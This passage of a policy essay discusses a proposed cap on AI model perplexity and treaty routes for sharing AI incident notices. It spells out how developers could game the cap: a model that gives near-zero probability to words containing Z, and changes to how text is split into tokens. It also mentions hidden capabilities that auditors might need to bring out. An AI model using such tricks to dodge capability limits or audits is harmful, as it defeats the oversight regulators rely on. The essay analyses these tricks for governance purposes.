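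*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". A developer can calculate perplexity before any further training, and the result is a number, which is harder to argue about than a written safety case. But Constantin also notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. The proposal says who must do what, but it lacks a trigger value, a date and a rule for what happens if a party doesn't respond, which are the parts that governments find hardest to agree on.

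#### How to game the measure

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, developers can easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a second stage of training, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks such as writing code. The loss figure comes from the first stage, so it would not change however much the model improved in the second.

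A day or two earlier, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, described one way a developer could game such a limit, which is to build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite.

A milder version of the trick is enough to meet a limit. Suppose the limit requires a perplexity of at least 6, and a company's model has a perplexity of 5. One token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the company trains the model to give those tokens a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰. The loss rises by about 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2, and perplexity becomes 5 × e^0.2, or about 6.1. The model now meets the limit but is almost as useful as before.

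How a developer splits text into tokens also changes the result. If two models predict a page equally well, each might have a total loss of 500 over the page. A model that reads the page as 250 tokens then has a loss per token of 2 and a perplexity of about 7.4, while one that reads it as 200 tokens has a loss per token of 2.5 and a perplexity of about 12.2. Averaging over characters instead of tokens removes this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for comparing companies. They are more worried about changes whose purpose is unclear, such as a new training objective that might be either honest research or a way around the limit.

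Auditors could catch the cruder tricks, but only by reading the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps training the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. That is deeper access than the United States, China or Russia has accepted in any AI inspection. The proposal therefore needs little verification only if everyone is honest.

#### What a cap might still achieve

Researchers could also keep finding better training methods under the limit without using them on large models. A company that later broke the rule could then catch up very quickly, and a thief could take the unused methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary limit provides more time and companies could improve a flawed standard later. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research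 on better training methods.

Others have suggested measuring what goes into models instead of how well they predict text. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. They accept that some harmless work will count towards the limit, because a narrower definition would let companies relabel their main projects to avoid it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company to monitor such figures and report incidents. Both approaches depend on company insiders or on outsiders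 who are given access.

Governments have further reasons to refuse the cap. Washington has already rejected a pause, and a cap would work like one for whichever company reached it first. China would probably see a limit set at today's frontier as a way to keep American companies ahead. OpenAI acknowledges that countries have a growing security interest in developing the most capable systems. The cap therefore fails the compliance condition for governments, because they would gain a lot by cheating and would be unlikely to be caught.

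The commitment may have better prospects among companies in one country, where a legislature could make it law and send in auditors. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is mildly encouraging. One published figures that companies rarely share, and less than two weeks later the other published the same kind of figures, though no agreement required it.

### Three routes to adoption

The choice of route depends on the commitment. Only states with nuclear weapons need to make a promise about nuclear decisions, but a warning about AI incidents is useful to any country with computers.

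#### Bilateral first

Two governments can agree quickly, and Washington and Beijing already have a channel. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) cites some experts who argue that such working groups can stop problems from escalating, even though the September summit produced no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 in Miami, where they could name the offices and publish a definition.

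The Medicare incident shows the weakness of this route. Australia is not part of the channel, so even a perfect American notice under it would have gone to Beijing, which the incident did not affect. It would be a clear sign of failure if, by the end of 2027, the two governments still had not named their offices, or the press had reported a serious incident between them and neither had used the channel.

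#### A small group, then open signature

A founding group might include the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They could test the offices, forms and deadlines before a hundred governments depended on them, and others could join later by accepting the same clauses. G7 leaders have already discussed sharing information about AI incidents.

China would probably call this a small circle, particularly if the founders could veto new members. The text should therefore let any government join by naming an office and accepting the clauses, without the founders' approval. That might put off some founders, who would have to send warnings to a rival. But they would owe a notice only when an incident affected that rival, and they would then have their own reasons to explain it. This approach would have failed if, after two years, every member was an American ally or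 members had stopped sending notices to anyone outside the original group.

#### A universal text with opt-outs

A UN text would include all the countries that an AI system might affect. China, Russia and most developing countries prefer the UN, and they can already propose a text in its consultations on "common understandings". According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the results are due by September 2027, when the UN reviews the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. But the first Dialogue's co-chairs recorded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which includes nearly every decision in the drafting table except the deadline.

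Opt-outs could help with some of this, because a universal text with opt-outs would cover countries that never get round to deciding, while a sign-on declaration covers only those that act to join. But a foreign ministry that joined through inertia is unlikely to set up an office that answers at night. The United States would probably opt out of the whole text or vote against it, which would leave the commitment without the country where most of the leading developers are based. A final text in which states merely "consider" sharing information would be another sign of failure.

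For incident notice, the second route looks best, with the US–China channel using the same definition so that the two could merge later. For nuclear decisions and testing methods, a bilateral or three-way text is enough to start. A UN resolution could still welcome the results, and would be more likely to pass if it didn't claim authority over them.

### Objections to modest commitments

Critics can fairly say that a modest text may give false assurance, because a year without notices barely helps to distinguish a safe year from one in which governments hid incidents. If there were four reportable incidents and governments reported each with a probability of 0.1, the chance of a year with no notices would still be about 0.66 (0.9⁴), compared with 1 if there were no incidents.

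The published count in clause 8 reduces this problem only if somebody compares it with other sources. Journalists, insurers and security companies also record incidents, so reviewers could ask why an intrusion reported in the press never produced a notice. Participants could also send a monthly test message, which would at least show that the offices work. Even with these checks, the count would not measure safety, and a later leak would probably contradict a minister who claimed it did.

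A weak text may also displace a strong one. The autonomous weapons talks lend some support to this objection, because governments that don't want a treaty can now tell everyone to wait for the experts in 2028. The evidence from companies points the other way, since California turned something close to a voluntary promise into law within two years. The difference may be that the company promises were never presented as the only way to address the subject. Clause 9 borrows that idea, but it can't stop a government from arguing in private that one agreement on AI is enough. Supporters of a binding treaty would be wise to keep working on their own draft while the modest text is under negotiation.

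The hardest objection to answer is that the leading powers will set the terms. Germany's Friedrich Merz raised a similar objection to the three-way summit in Shenzhen, calling it a "Yalta format", according to Reuters. At Yalta in 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders settled much of Europe's future without most of the countries concerned. Two governments that define a "serious" incident for themselves will naturally think of attacks on their own networks, while a smaller country might care more about a foreign system that wrongly cut off welfare payments.

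The model clauses help a little. An affected government can ask questions without the sender's permission, and any member can propose a wider trigger at the yearly meeting. The founders could still reject the proposal, and most of the evidence about an incident would remain in the developer's home country. A small state may have to choose between joining on terms it did not write and receiving no warnings. The founders could at least pay for its delegates to attend the review, which would cost very little and meet Zambia's complaint about the UN Dialogue.
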